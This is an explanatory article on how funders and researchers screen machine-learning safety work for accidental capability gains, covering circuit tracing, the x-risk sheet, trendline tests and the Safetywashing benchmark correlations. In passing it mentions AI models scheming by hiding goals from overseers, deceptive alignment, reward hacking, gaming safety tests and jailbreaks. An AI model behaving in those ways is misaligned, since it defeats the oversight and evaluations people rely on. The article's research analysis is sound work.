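# Screening machine-learning research for its contribution to safety and to capabilities

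## What is screened, who screens it and why

Screening AI research means checking, formally or informally, whether a piece of work should get money, staff, publication or help from an AI model, given its likely effect on how safe and how powerful AI systems are. Grant-makers, training programmes, AI companies and individual researchers all do it. The research they screen is in machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems such as chatbots acquire their abilities from data. Much of the safety work yields knowledge about how models function, which is useful to anyone who builds them.

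Circuit tracing is one example. To produce each piece of its answer, a language model performs a very large number of internal calculations, most of which do not affect the result. Researchers who trace a circuit look for the small part that does. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a free software library for this purpose and described it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The library draws an attribution graph, a partial map of the internal steps that led a model to a given output. Users can then change the value of a single feature, an internal pattern with a recognisable meaning, and see whether the output changes.

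This is useful to safety teams. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that sorts the parts of such a graph into groups, then uses one language model to propose a description of each group and another to score the description. Its developers applied it to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice, and found interpretable groups of components responsible for the advice. Google DeepMind (2025) released a related set of tools, Gemma Scope 2, hoping researchers would use it to audit AI agents and to reduce jailbreaks, sycophancy and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

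Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability software, advertises its platform for debugging and improving models in *Build AI models the way you write software*, with the line "The same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". This is a sales page, so it is better evidence of demand than of results. The company's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on texts that solve sums in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's researchers can use interpretability tools to break a training step into labelled parts, and they aim to keep the mathematical improvement while removing the pirate speech. If the unwanted habit were deception instead, the same procedure would count as safety work. The essay promises that this method will both help models learn more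 from fewer examples and give developers closer control over the values models pick up in training.

### Capabilities, externalities and differential progress

General capabilities are abilities that make an AI system more powerful across many tasks. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave a list of them in their 2022 series *Pragmatic AI Safety* that is still a reference point. Its items can be sorted into four groups. Those about handling information are general prediction, classification, state estimation, reasoning, generation and data compression. Those about action are planning, optimisation, sequential decision making, doing research, pursuing open-ended goals and using the Internet. Those about learning are supervised and self-supervised learning, efficiency, scalability and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then build the next ones.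 Those about serving a user are helpfulness, informativeness and executing clear instructions.

The list of capabilities leaves out specialised applications such as climate modelling but includes helpfulness, which may surprise readers who equate being helpful with being well-behaved. A team that trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully can sincerely regard this as safety work, but under this list it is also capabilities work.

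Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, introduced the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. For example, a researcher might improve a model's score on a safety measure by making the model more capable in general, rather than by making it safer at the same level of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard the effect of such a gain on overall safety as unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

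Differential progress is progress that advances safety more than capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance between the two, and suggest that more cautious researchers aim for work with almost no effect on capabilities. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* sets the more demanding standard of speeding up safety features while slowing down more dangerous developments. An individual researcher can try to improve the balance alone, but slowing down dangerous developments requires influence over what other people build.

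Dual-use research, a related idea from older debates about weapons and biology, is research whose results can serve both protective and harmful purposes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that find software flaws, which help defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them. The harm in that example depends on who has the tool, whereas a capabilities externality can arise even when everyone who takes up a result merely wants a better product.

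A simpler approach would be to sort research by its label. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does this, counting alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability, and testing as safety research, and the training of stronger models as capability research. This rough sorting is arguably good enough for modeling how a company divides its computing power, which is the paper's purpose. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) instead argues that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable", using interpretability as the example. The second view is the safer starting point for screening. Circuit tracing is labeled safety research whichever team uses it, so a funder cannot predict from the label what the work will lead to.

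### Two conceptions of safety research

Safety research, in the loosest sense, is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. People disagree about how much the term should cover.

On the narrow conception, safety research is the attempt to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this conception to the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that an AI far more intelligent than people could lead to outcomes so extreme, good or bad, that research on its goals has to come first. Yudkowsky argued that any such AI built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical agenda, with problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers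 wanted.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a much wider definition of AI safety. A project qualifies if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any size from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy therefore count alongside terrorism and loss of control. They observe that many safety researchers would accept this definition but still treat topics such as bias and misinformation as marginal.

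They defend the wide conception with two tests. A good concept should explain why the accepted topics of a field belong together, and philosophical work on power-seeking agents and engineering work on anomaly detection seem to share only the aim of preventing harm. It should also help to reduce harm, and they argue that setting research priorities on the merits of each project will do this better than setting them by an arbitrary boundary. Some work can still fall outside the wide conception, such as research on whether AI gives some people illegitimate power over others or on how AI might help people to flourish, because such work need not be about reducing harm.

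*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that aims which share a name can conflict. Reducing hallucinations helps anyone who wants sound answers from a model, but it might also strengthen abilities the model would need for scheming, which means hiding its real goals from the people who oversee it. The paper presents this as a question for experiment and does not estimate how often it happens. Still, the possibility means that a screener cannot treat "reduces harm" as a single quantity when assessing a project.

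The same project can count as safety research on the wide conception but not on the narrow one. Suppose a team uses circuit tracing to find and remove the components that make a hospital's chatbot repeat patients' details from its training data. On the wide conception this is clearly safety research, since leaking private training data is one of the harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini have in mind. On the narrow conception it is ordinary product work, because it does not address a potential catastrophe. Now suppose the method also makes chatbots in general cheaper to train. A funder with the wide conception would weigh that capability gain against the benefit to patients, while a funder with the narrow conception would see no safety benefit to weigh against it and would probably refuse. The funders could reach these different decisions while agreeing on every fact about the experiment, so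 anyone who screens research has to decide which harms count before estimating anything.

### The four decision points

Screening happens when someone funds the work, chooses the people and the project, decides whether to publish, or asks an AI model to help.

At the first point, the funder decides, through its staff and reviewers. Funders make part of this decision before any proposal exists, by announcing what they want. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists research problems for its Alignment Project. One is whether a theory of training could predict how sensitive a model is to its training data, which AISI hopes would help prevent certain failures in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Such a theory would presumably interest every company that trains models, and a reviewer would have to judge it without any results.

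Training programmes, mentors and the heads of research teams choose people and projects. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, for example, built the circuit-tracing library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Mentors like these see the work while its direction can still be changed, which grant reviewers seldom do.

The authors and their employer decide whether to publish, sometimes together with a journal or conference. Anthropic published the library so that "anyone can build on our research", which includes product teams, and an open release can't be withdrawn. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that authors screen their own work at this stage, and provide a form, the X-Risk Sheet, on which researchers analyse how their safety paper bears on existential risk. The judgement is easier at this point because the results are known,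 but refusing to publish achieves less because the team has already learned from them.

Access to AI models for research is the newest of the four. The company that runs the model uses written rules and automatic classifiers to decide which research the model will assist and for whom. The model may decline to help with a project even if the researcher's funder, mentor and employer all approve of it.

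### Why anyone screens at all

The basic worry is that a safety project could make dangerous systems arrive sooner, leaving everyone else working on safety less time to finish. The harm from that lost time may outweigh the benefit of the project's findings.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* models a fund that pays for alignment work, with a number ρ for how closely that work is tied to capabilities. At ρ = 0 the work is pure differential progress. As ρ approaches 1, the money goes into the race the fund is meant to calm, and the scheme is worse than doing nothing. If ρ is below a critical value, the scheme succeeds at a large enough scale. At or above that value no scale suffices, so more money cannot always make up for a poor choice of projects. The critical value falls as the gap in safety grows, so the scheme can tolerate the least overlap with capabilities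 when safety is furthest behind. The model is simplified, and nobody has measured ρ for a real fund.

A serious objection to screening starts from a point that Hendrycks and Mazeika make themselves. They answer researchers who want to advance capabilities in order to study safety by saying that capabilities research is "obviously not neglected" and that the rest of the field will supply the advances. But if so many others are working on capabilities, a side effect of one safety project may add very little to what would have happened anyway. This addition, the project's counterfactual effect, is what matters. The case for screening is therefore weak where a result merely repeats what product teams are about to find, and much stronger where safety researchers are likely to find something first.

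The worry has become more pressing in 2026 because AI does a growing share of AI research. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a warning that capabilities may advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

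AI is speeding up a good deal of research but cannot yet replace the people who have the new ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's own work and finds their performance uneven. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

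Even partial automation of AI research changes how a screener weighs a safety project's side effects on capabilities. If a project happened to make models better at coding or running experiments, the effect used to be mainly on products. Now the improved model also helps develop its successor, so a small side effect can grow. Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. They recommend that companies track the automation of safety and capabilities research separately. When they wrote, in March 2026, it was unclear whether AI was raising the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams.

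## How safety research can speed up AI capabilities

Screening a safety project starts with listing the ways it could make AI systems more powerful. The researcher's intentions help little here, because other people can use a published result for their own purposes. For example, *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on reward modelling (training one model to predict which outputs of another model people would approve of), says that the work was intended to improve safety but may also contribute to capability gains. Labels such as "alignment" also help little, because they mostly describe what the researcher is trying to do.

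### Routes from safety work to capabilities

In the simplest case, a safety technique itself makes models better. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, seemed unlikely to do this because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training considerably more expensive. Yet other researchers have used it to improve the overall performance of language models, as noted by Hendrycks and Mazeika, who regard this as a one-off with little room for further gains. They may be right, but a reviewer who looked only at the original image experiments would have had no reason to expect any improvement in language models.

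A safety finding can also give capabilities researchers an idea. The best-known example is the discovery of induction heads, an interpretability result that later capabilities papers cited as a motivation. Anomaly detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike those a model has processed before, might similarly inspire work on active learning, in which a model selects the examples it would learn most from. Hendrycks and Mazeika raise this possibility but note that there has been little crossover so far. This route is the hardest to foresee because the reviewer has to guess what ideas other researchers will have. It helps to ask which capabilities team would most want to read the paper and what they would try after reading it.

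AI development involves a lot of trial and error, so tools that shorten each trial let developers run more of them. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers marked actions as moral or immoral, to test whether an AI player behaves well. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a software library so that GPT-2, an early language model, generated text more efficiently. The speed-up had nothing to do with morality, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list it as a contribution to capabilities research, though a minor one because other tools already offered similar gains. Interpretability tools for debugging, such as those Goodfire sells, could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Better reward models could also reduce the specialist knowledge needed to train a system. *The Expertise Problem* treats this as a danger, because more people could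 then train advanced systems for antisocial purposes.

A safety evaluation does not itself change the model being tested, but it can speed up capabilities if developers train models to fix the failures it reveals. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another when people cannot judge whether they are correct. The researchers deliberately removed all capabilities ideas from the paper. They still conceded that later work on making models pass the checks could improve capabilities, though they did not think this particularly likely. Training on a safety test can also teach a model to pass it while misbehaving in ways the test does not cover. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, recommends keeping evaluation materials secure and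 maintaining them over time, partly to make them harder for developers to game.

Evaluations can also draw out dangerous abilities. Testers checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon have to try hard to make it help, and the methods that work for them would also work for a criminal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) pairs a test of hazardous knowledge, including knowledge about biological and cyber weapons, with a method for making models unlearn it. A developer can use the test to confirm that the knowledge is gone, but someone retraining the model for harm could also use it to confirm that the knowledge has come back.

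A safeguard can make a product fit to sell sooner. *The Singapore Consensus* limits itself to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", but it also presents trust as what will let people adopt AI with confidence. Whether faster adoption is good depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company refuses to release any system that it believes has more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and it has a system at 3%. Safety research lowers the figure to 0.9%, and the company releases the system. If the company would otherwise never have released it, the research has raised the system's risk to the world from zero to 0.9%. If competition would have led the company to release it anyway, the research has cut that risk by 70%. The 1% limit may also be far too high, because the company would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

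Hendrycks and Woodside accept that safer systems are more likely to reach the market, but judge this effect very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. They offer no measurement, and a funder needs a slightly different comparison, between the earlier release and the safety benefit of the same project. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the "safety tax", the lost capability and extra engineering that come with a safety technique, and argues that developers are more likely to use techniques with a low tax. A low tax counts in a project's favour because a safeguard has to be used to protect anyone, but low-tax safeguards also delay a release least.

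Safety research can also speed up AI capabilities by changing what people believe about AI, even if it doesn't improve the models themselves. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents a way to read and adjust a model's internal states. The paper argues that the method does not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed. But it raises the concern that people may become less worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and that companies or countries may then race harder.

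Finally, safety research draws attention and talent into AI. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* announced $100,000 in prizes for safety papers at a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Such prizes may pull researchers out of capabilities work, or they may help train newcomers whom capabilities teams later hire. Hendrycks and Woodside observe that any discussion of existential risk could attract investment to AI, but reply that anyone who took this objection seriously would have to stop discussing the risk altogether. The effect of a single paper is probably too small to consider, but it deserves more thought for a training programme, which mainly produces researchers.

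*The Singapore Consensus* holds that certain safety advances, including some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, offer minimal competitive edge. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The minimal edge is a good reason for rival companies to cooperate, but a weaker reason to expect that these advances won't speed up capabilities, because a result that helps every company equally still speeds up the whole field.

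### Splitting truthfulness into its parts

Some safety goals include a capability goal, and it can help to separate the two. Hendrycks and Woodside, for example, divide truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs about the world), calibration (reporting beliefs with the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting beliefs as the model represents them internally). They count accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals.

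Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 factual questions correctly, and a team working on accuracy raises that to 80. The added knowledge can help with any task, including designing the model's successor. This is why Hendrycks and Woodside count accuracy as a capability. A model that was as good as possible at finding the truth would be a general research tool, and people would probably use it for capabilities research.

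A team working on calibration would leave the 70 right answers alone and train the model to report 70% confidence. This would add no knowledge to the model, but its users would have a better idea of how often to check its answers. Suppose that in ten of the 30 wrong answers, the model represented the right answer internally but stated something else. Making the model honest would correct those ten answers, also without adding knowledge.

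The honest model now scores 80 as well. The score alone doesn't show whether the team improved accuracy or honesty, so when a project aims to make models "more truthful", a screener has to find out which of the two it will change. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work specifically on calibration and honesty. That work can still improve capabilities, because informativeness is on their own list of general capabilities and a model that stops withholding what it knows becomes more informative. A well-calibrated agent can also better judge when to look something up, which should help it with long tasks. These gains are probably much smaller than those from a general increase in knowledge, so it is still worth distinguishing work on honesty and calibration from work on accuracy.

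### Why scalable oversight does not split cleanly

Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI work that they cannot easily check. For example, one model might write a long program while a second model, the critic, helps a human reviewer look for faults. The same three parts seem to fit at first. The reviewer's verdicts can become more accurate, the reviewer can get better at recognising which programs are too hard to judge, and the critic can honestly report every fault it finds.

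A critic's verdicts are a safeguard when the developer uses them to keep faulty programs out of use. If the developer uses the same verdicts as training rewards, the model learns to write better programs. It learns from each fault that the critic honestly reports, so making the critic more honest improves capabilities, much as making it more accurate does.

It is hard to separate detecting deliberate sabotage, as safety research, from detecting ordinary mistakes, as capabilities research. A reviewer cannot tell which kind of fault is present before finding it, and a method good enough to expose well-hidden sabotage would presumably expose many innocent bugs too.

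One argument for accepting the overlap is that, according to *The Expertise Problem*, better reward modelling should narrow the gap between tasks that matter for alignment and tasks whose goals are easy to specify, where raw capabilities are further ahead. The researchers call this outcome uncertain. If companies apply the better feedback mainly to their products, the gap may not narrow at all.

### Capability gains that improve safety by accident

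Capabilities research can improve safety without anyone intending it. Researchers developed self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data without human labels, primarily to make models more capable. It also made them more robust and better at estimating their own uncertainty. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that an agent with a better model of the world is less likely to cause harm it did not foresee, and that one that plans further ahead might avoid steps it cannot undo.

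Accidental capability gains can make a safety score misleading. Among ordinary image classifiers, for instance, the more accurate ones tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A team that simply trained a more accurate classifier could truthfully report progress on anomaly detection. Only a comparison with the usual trend between accuracy and anomaly detection would show that the team had added nothing to safety beyond the effect of greater accuracy. This problem applies as much to sincere teams as to those engaged in safetywashing, which means presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

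### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed an x-risk sheet for people writing safety papers. It has 15 questions, of which seven need a written answer and eight are boxes to tick.

The first eight questions concern the long-term benefit. The researcher explains how the work should reduce existential risk, names the hazards it addresses directly and the background factors it affects, such as safety culture, and describes a future in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. Four boxes then list possible weaknesses: fragile results, tasks on which no practical system could ever markedly outperform people, methods that depend on human reliability, and methods that reduce capability so much that competitive pressure would discourage their use.

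The next six questions are about the balance between safety and capabilities. The researcher first argues that the work improves safety more than it improves capabilities, then plays devil's advocate and describes a way in which it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. The boxes in this part are for work that

- advances a task usually considered capabilities research;
- helps with anything on the long list of general capabilities;
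- concerns a skill that general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts in people;
- improves safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities.

The last question is for doubts and clarifications. The form has no total score and includes a warning that no single answer is decisive.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers, which show how much the answers depend on the judgement of the person filling them in. On the sheet for Jiminy Cricket, they admit that the team made text generation more efficient. Efficiency is on the list of general capabilities, but they leave that box empty because the gain was marginal. This is reasonable, though another author could use the same reasoning to excuse a larger gain. For a theoretical paper on why AI agents tend to seek power, they answer the devil's-advocate question with "N/A".

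Few researchers have used the sheet. The NeurIPS workshop gave them a reason to write this kind of analysis by setting aside $50,000 of its prize money for papers that adequately explained their relation to existential risk. *The Expertise Problem* included a sheet in November 2022, as did *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, the consistency-checks paper and *Representation Engineering* in 2023. *HarmBench*, a well-known framework for testing attacks on models, followed in February 2024 and *The WMDP Benchmark* in March. These are the only known examples. Hendrycks himself co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, *HarmBench* and *The WMDP Benchmark*, the most prominent of these papers, so their use of the sheet is not independent evidence of its appeal.

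The completed sheets also vary in quality. *The Expertise Problem* names specific ways in which its results could do harm. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* concedes only that it hastens AI in the way any comprehensive model of society might, which gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. A sheet at least records a claim that critics can dispute, but there is no good evidence that filling one in has led a researcher to change or drop a project.

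Some recent papers have a short statement instead. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), which presents a method for giving safe answers to harmful questions, acknowledges that alignment techniques can have dual uses and asserts that the benefits significantly outweigh the risks. The researchers' release policy is more informative. They trained one component of their system to be unsafe and withhold its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to avoid making harmful capabilities easier to obtain.

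### Judging research risk by risk

Critics of the whole approach think a single balance between safety and capabilities is too crude. AI poses many risks, and a project can reduce one while increasing another, so the critics want reviewers to estimate a project's effect on each risk separately.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that better alignment can lower the risk of an AI takeover and raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, even if the system becomes no more intelligent. The paper considers a future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. Such an AI may take power from humanity if it is misaligned. Aligning it makes it do what its operators want, which also makes it more useful to operators who want to rule everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this trade-off is inevitable, but they argue that many current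 alignment techniques plausibly make misuse worse.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods used to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can equally well stop it from discussing history or politics. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A reviewer who checks only whether research advances capabilities would not object to work on more reliable refusals, because refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre does not make a model more powerful. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they want researchers to consider deliberate misuse of their methods. They also call for better auditing and for competition between models, so that no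 single provider controls what people can find out.

The critics are right that the single balance misses effects like these, but it has two advantages. General capabilities contribute to most of the serious risks, including takeover, misuse and racing, so they deserve their own entry on any list. A long list of risks would also give an author more chances to find one that the project reduces. The x-risk sheet isn't limited to this balance, because its devil's-advocate question covers existential risks of every kind. In their sheet for a paper on anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that the technique could help totalitarian regimes entrench themselves.

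Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask only for a short dual-use assessment in each alignment paper. For research on refusals, the assessment might record that the work has almost no effect on capabilities, makes models less useful to terrorists and gives censors more power. The reviewer would still have to decide how much risk of censorship to accept in exchange for protection against terrorism, and the answer could well depend on which governments and companies are likely to use the method.

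## Measuring safety gains apart from capability gains

An author who fills in an x-risk sheet argues that a project helps safety more than capabilities. If the project produces a model or a training method, a reviewer can also ask for measurements. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both the safety property the researchers want to improve and something that usually rises with general capability, such as accuracy in labelling photographs or the reward an AI agent earns in Atari games. The reviewer can then compare both results with those of existing models to see whether the project improved safety more than ordinary progress would have.

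### The trendline test

Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection to illustrate the comparison. A detector scores each input by how unusual it is, and researchers usually grade the detector by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of anomalies the detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags, at every alarm threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

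Their 2022 chart plots image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and by their AUROC, which measures how often a classifier ranks an anomaly as stranger than an ordinary image. The points rise along a line. Greater accuracy alone moves a classifier along the line, while differential progress moves it above the line. At 100% accuracy, the line reaches only about 88% AUROC. On this trend, a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would still get the ranking wrong about one time in eight, so closing the gap takes work on anomaly detection itself.

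Suppose, using invented numbers, that the line runs from 80% AUROC at 70% accuracy to 88% AUROC at 100% accuracy, so AUROC rises by about 0.27 points for each point of accuracy. A classifier with 76% accuracy and 81.6% AUROC is on the line.

- Method A raises its accuracy to 80% and its AUROC to 82.7%. The inventors could truthfully advertise better anomaly detection, but the line predicts 82.7% for any classifier with 80% accuracy, so method A gains nothing beyond the trend.
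- Method B leaves accuracy at 76% and raises AUROC to 86%, which is 4.4 points above the line. A team relying on accuracy alone would need a classifier that is right 92.5% of the time to match it.

Many real methods would fall in between. If method C took the classifier to 80% accuracy and 86% AUROC, it would be 3.3 points above the line but also have a capabilities externality of four points of accuracy. The test separates these two amounts, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the safety gain is worth the externality.

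The result also depends on which models the reviewer uses to draw the line. These should be ordinary models. If half the models on the chart already used special anomaly-detection methods, the line would be higher and a new method would look worse than it is. Classifiers also scatter around the line, so a gain no larger than the usual scatter may be luck.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability

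In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. A safety benchmark makes safetywashing easy if more capable models nearly always do better on it. To find out which benchmarks have this weakness, they tested 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most across the models. If B is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of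 weights, then model i scores (B · PC₁)ᵢ. Among the chat models, scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models'.

Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, arranging the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9.

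For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another among chat models. Ren and colleagues therefore argue that a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability measures little else. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
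|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Solving language problems chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
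| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that a computer has optimised | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

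"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the benchmarks it examined tracked capability closely. The pattern was similar for the estimated computing power used to train 21 chat models, which had a correlation of 0.83 with TruthfulQA scores and 0.92 with QuALITY scores. A company could therefore improve on these tests just by spending more on training. More capable models did worse on some benchmarks, including sycophancy, so a company that improves its sycophancy score has probably done some work on sycophancy.

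The arguments for treating a benchmark as a safety test predicted its correlation with capability poorly. People defend ANLI and GCG with much the same argument, that a safe model must withstand inputs designed to fool it, yet their correlations are 0.82 and −0.28. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences to questions from an ordinary language test. Its correlation is 0.66, against 0.62 for the original questions, so the changes did not make it a distinct test of safety. For following explicit rules, the correlation was 0.42 in simple cases and 0.16 when a user was trying to make the model break them.

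Small changes in a benchmark's design can greatly change its correlation with capabilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so a model has to avoid filling the gap with a stereotype. Scores on this set have a correlation of −0.37 with capabilities. A second set supplies the missing information, which turns the task into reading comprehension, and the correlation rises to 0.77. The BBQ paper presents the second set as a contrast to the first, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported performance on the second set as a safety result for its Gemma models. Funders that set performance criteria are likely to face similar confusion, especially because applicants have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work.

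Hendrycks had the idea for this study and made the main decisions about its framing. He also helped create several of the benchmarks, so he was partly evaluating his own work. The results don't look self-serving, though, since his ETHICS benchmark was among those most closely correlated with capability.

Some of the study's conclusions go further than its data. Ren and colleagues describe many methods for scalable oversight as repackaged capabilities work, partly because GPQA and QuALITY track capability. But GPQA's creators wanted questions hard enough for experiments on oversight. Those experiments test how much a method helps a person judge answers they could not have judged alone, which a model's unaided score on the questions doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, but their correlations show only that MT-Bench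 and Chatbot Arena are bad measures of alignment, which an alignment theorist could accept.

### Limits of the test

A correlation across models can differ greatly from the effect of a method on one model. Calibration is an example. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Among chat models, better Brier scores have a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the score into two terms. The first is the calibration error, which is the squared gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. When p is above one half, this term shrinks as the model gets more accurate, even if its calibration stays the same.

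A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a Brier score of 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, where the first term measures calibration error and the second depends only on accuracy. A second model that is right 90% of the time but always states 80% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better (lower) despite its worse calibration. An earlier version of the first model that was equally accurate but always stated 95% confidence would score about 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.27. The accuracy term is the same for both versions, so the whole improvement from 0.27 to 0.21 comes from calibration. The Brier score is therefore misleading for comparing calibration across different companies' models, but it works well for testing a method on a fixed model.

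Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep the model fixed without a stronger incentive. Early research on recognising blurred or noisy images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer measures with the control built in, such as root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the second term and has a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. This is good advice for benchmark designers, but a funder is in a stronger position than the field as a whole because it can require applicants to compare a model with and without their method.

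Correlations also depend on which models are tested. ANLI consists of problems that the best models of its day got wrong, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that were especially hard for classifiers to label correctly. Both may once have measured something other than general ability, but by 2024 their scores mostly reflected it. When models write out their answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation between truthfulness and capability is 0.75 among base models but only 0.33 among chat models.

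With only 26 chat models in the sample, a measured correlation of 0.33, as for Discrim-Eval, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Eight of the models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The sample also mixes tiny models with very large ones. A benchmark can easily distinguish those two groups without distinguishing among the leading models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. The correlations describe the models of early 2024 and may not hold for those of late 2026.

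A property that tracks capability may still be important for safety. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers work on other problems instead, since the property will probably improve anyway as models get larger. This makes sense if the improvement comes soon enough. But Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, so it could be 1 even if the best model still gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of twenty. People using that model would benefit from a fix now. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good either, since scoring models by tossing coins would also give a correlation close to zero.

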